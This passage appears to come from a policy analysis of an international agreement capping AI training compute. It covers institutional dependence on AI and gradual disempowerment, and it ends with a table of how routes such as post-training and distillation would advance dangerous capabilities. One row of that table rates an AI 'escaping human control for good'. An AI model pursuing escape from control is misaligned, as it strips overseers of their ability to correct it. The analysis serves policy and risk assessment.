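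Institutions can become dependent too. If 60% of a country's hospitals used the same model to decide which patients to see first, a hidden flaw would affect all of them at once, and they might no longer have enough trained staff to manage without the model. In 2025, Chinese companies turned off some AI functions nationwide during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating. Turning off the systems that run hospitals and power dispatch would be far harder, even if officials had good reason to distrust them.

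A slower danger, described by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that people lose their influence over governments and companies. These institutions have usually had to give some weight to what people want because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, governments and companies need people less, and ordinary people lose their leverage. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Critics can reply that laws, elections and property do not depend entirely on people's usefulness as workers, and that earlier machines replaced a great deal of labor without ending democracy. Those machines, however, could not also do the work of officials, police and managers.

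None of the application-sparing terms limits how widely a state uses AI. Some would probably speed up its spread, since limiting research compute shifts chips to serving customers. A ceiling on capability would leave people the work that current models do badly. This would slow their loss of influence but wouldn't reverse any dependence on AI that had already developed.

An international agreement may be the wrong place to deal with these dangers. Most of the harm falls on the state that deploys the AI, so that state has a reason to limit it at home, for example by requiring hospitals to keep enough staff to work without AI. This reason weakens when each government fears that its rival's economy will grow faster. An agreed limit on deployment would also burden an application-focused state more than any other term.

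### Capabilities and routes

The table gives rough judgments of how far each route would advance a dangerous capability if the agreement capped new training at 10²⁴ FLOP but left existing models in use and allowed small amounts of post-training.

| Capability | Existing models | Post-training | Distillation | More inference | Specialized models | User data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Already strong | Large gain | Spreads it widely | Large gain | Little | Some gain |
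| Helping a novice make a known pathogen | Uncertain, small in mid-2025 | Some gain | Spreads it widely | Little | Some gain | Little |
| Designing a new pathogen | Not shown | Some gain | Little | Little | Possibly a large gain | None |
| Doing AI research without people | Partial | Large gain | Spreads it to followers | Some gain | Little | Some gain |
| Escaping human control for good | Unlikely | Possible over time | Little | Some gain | Little | Little |
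| Replacing people across the economy | Partial | Large gain | Makes it cheaper | Some gain | Some gain | Some gain |
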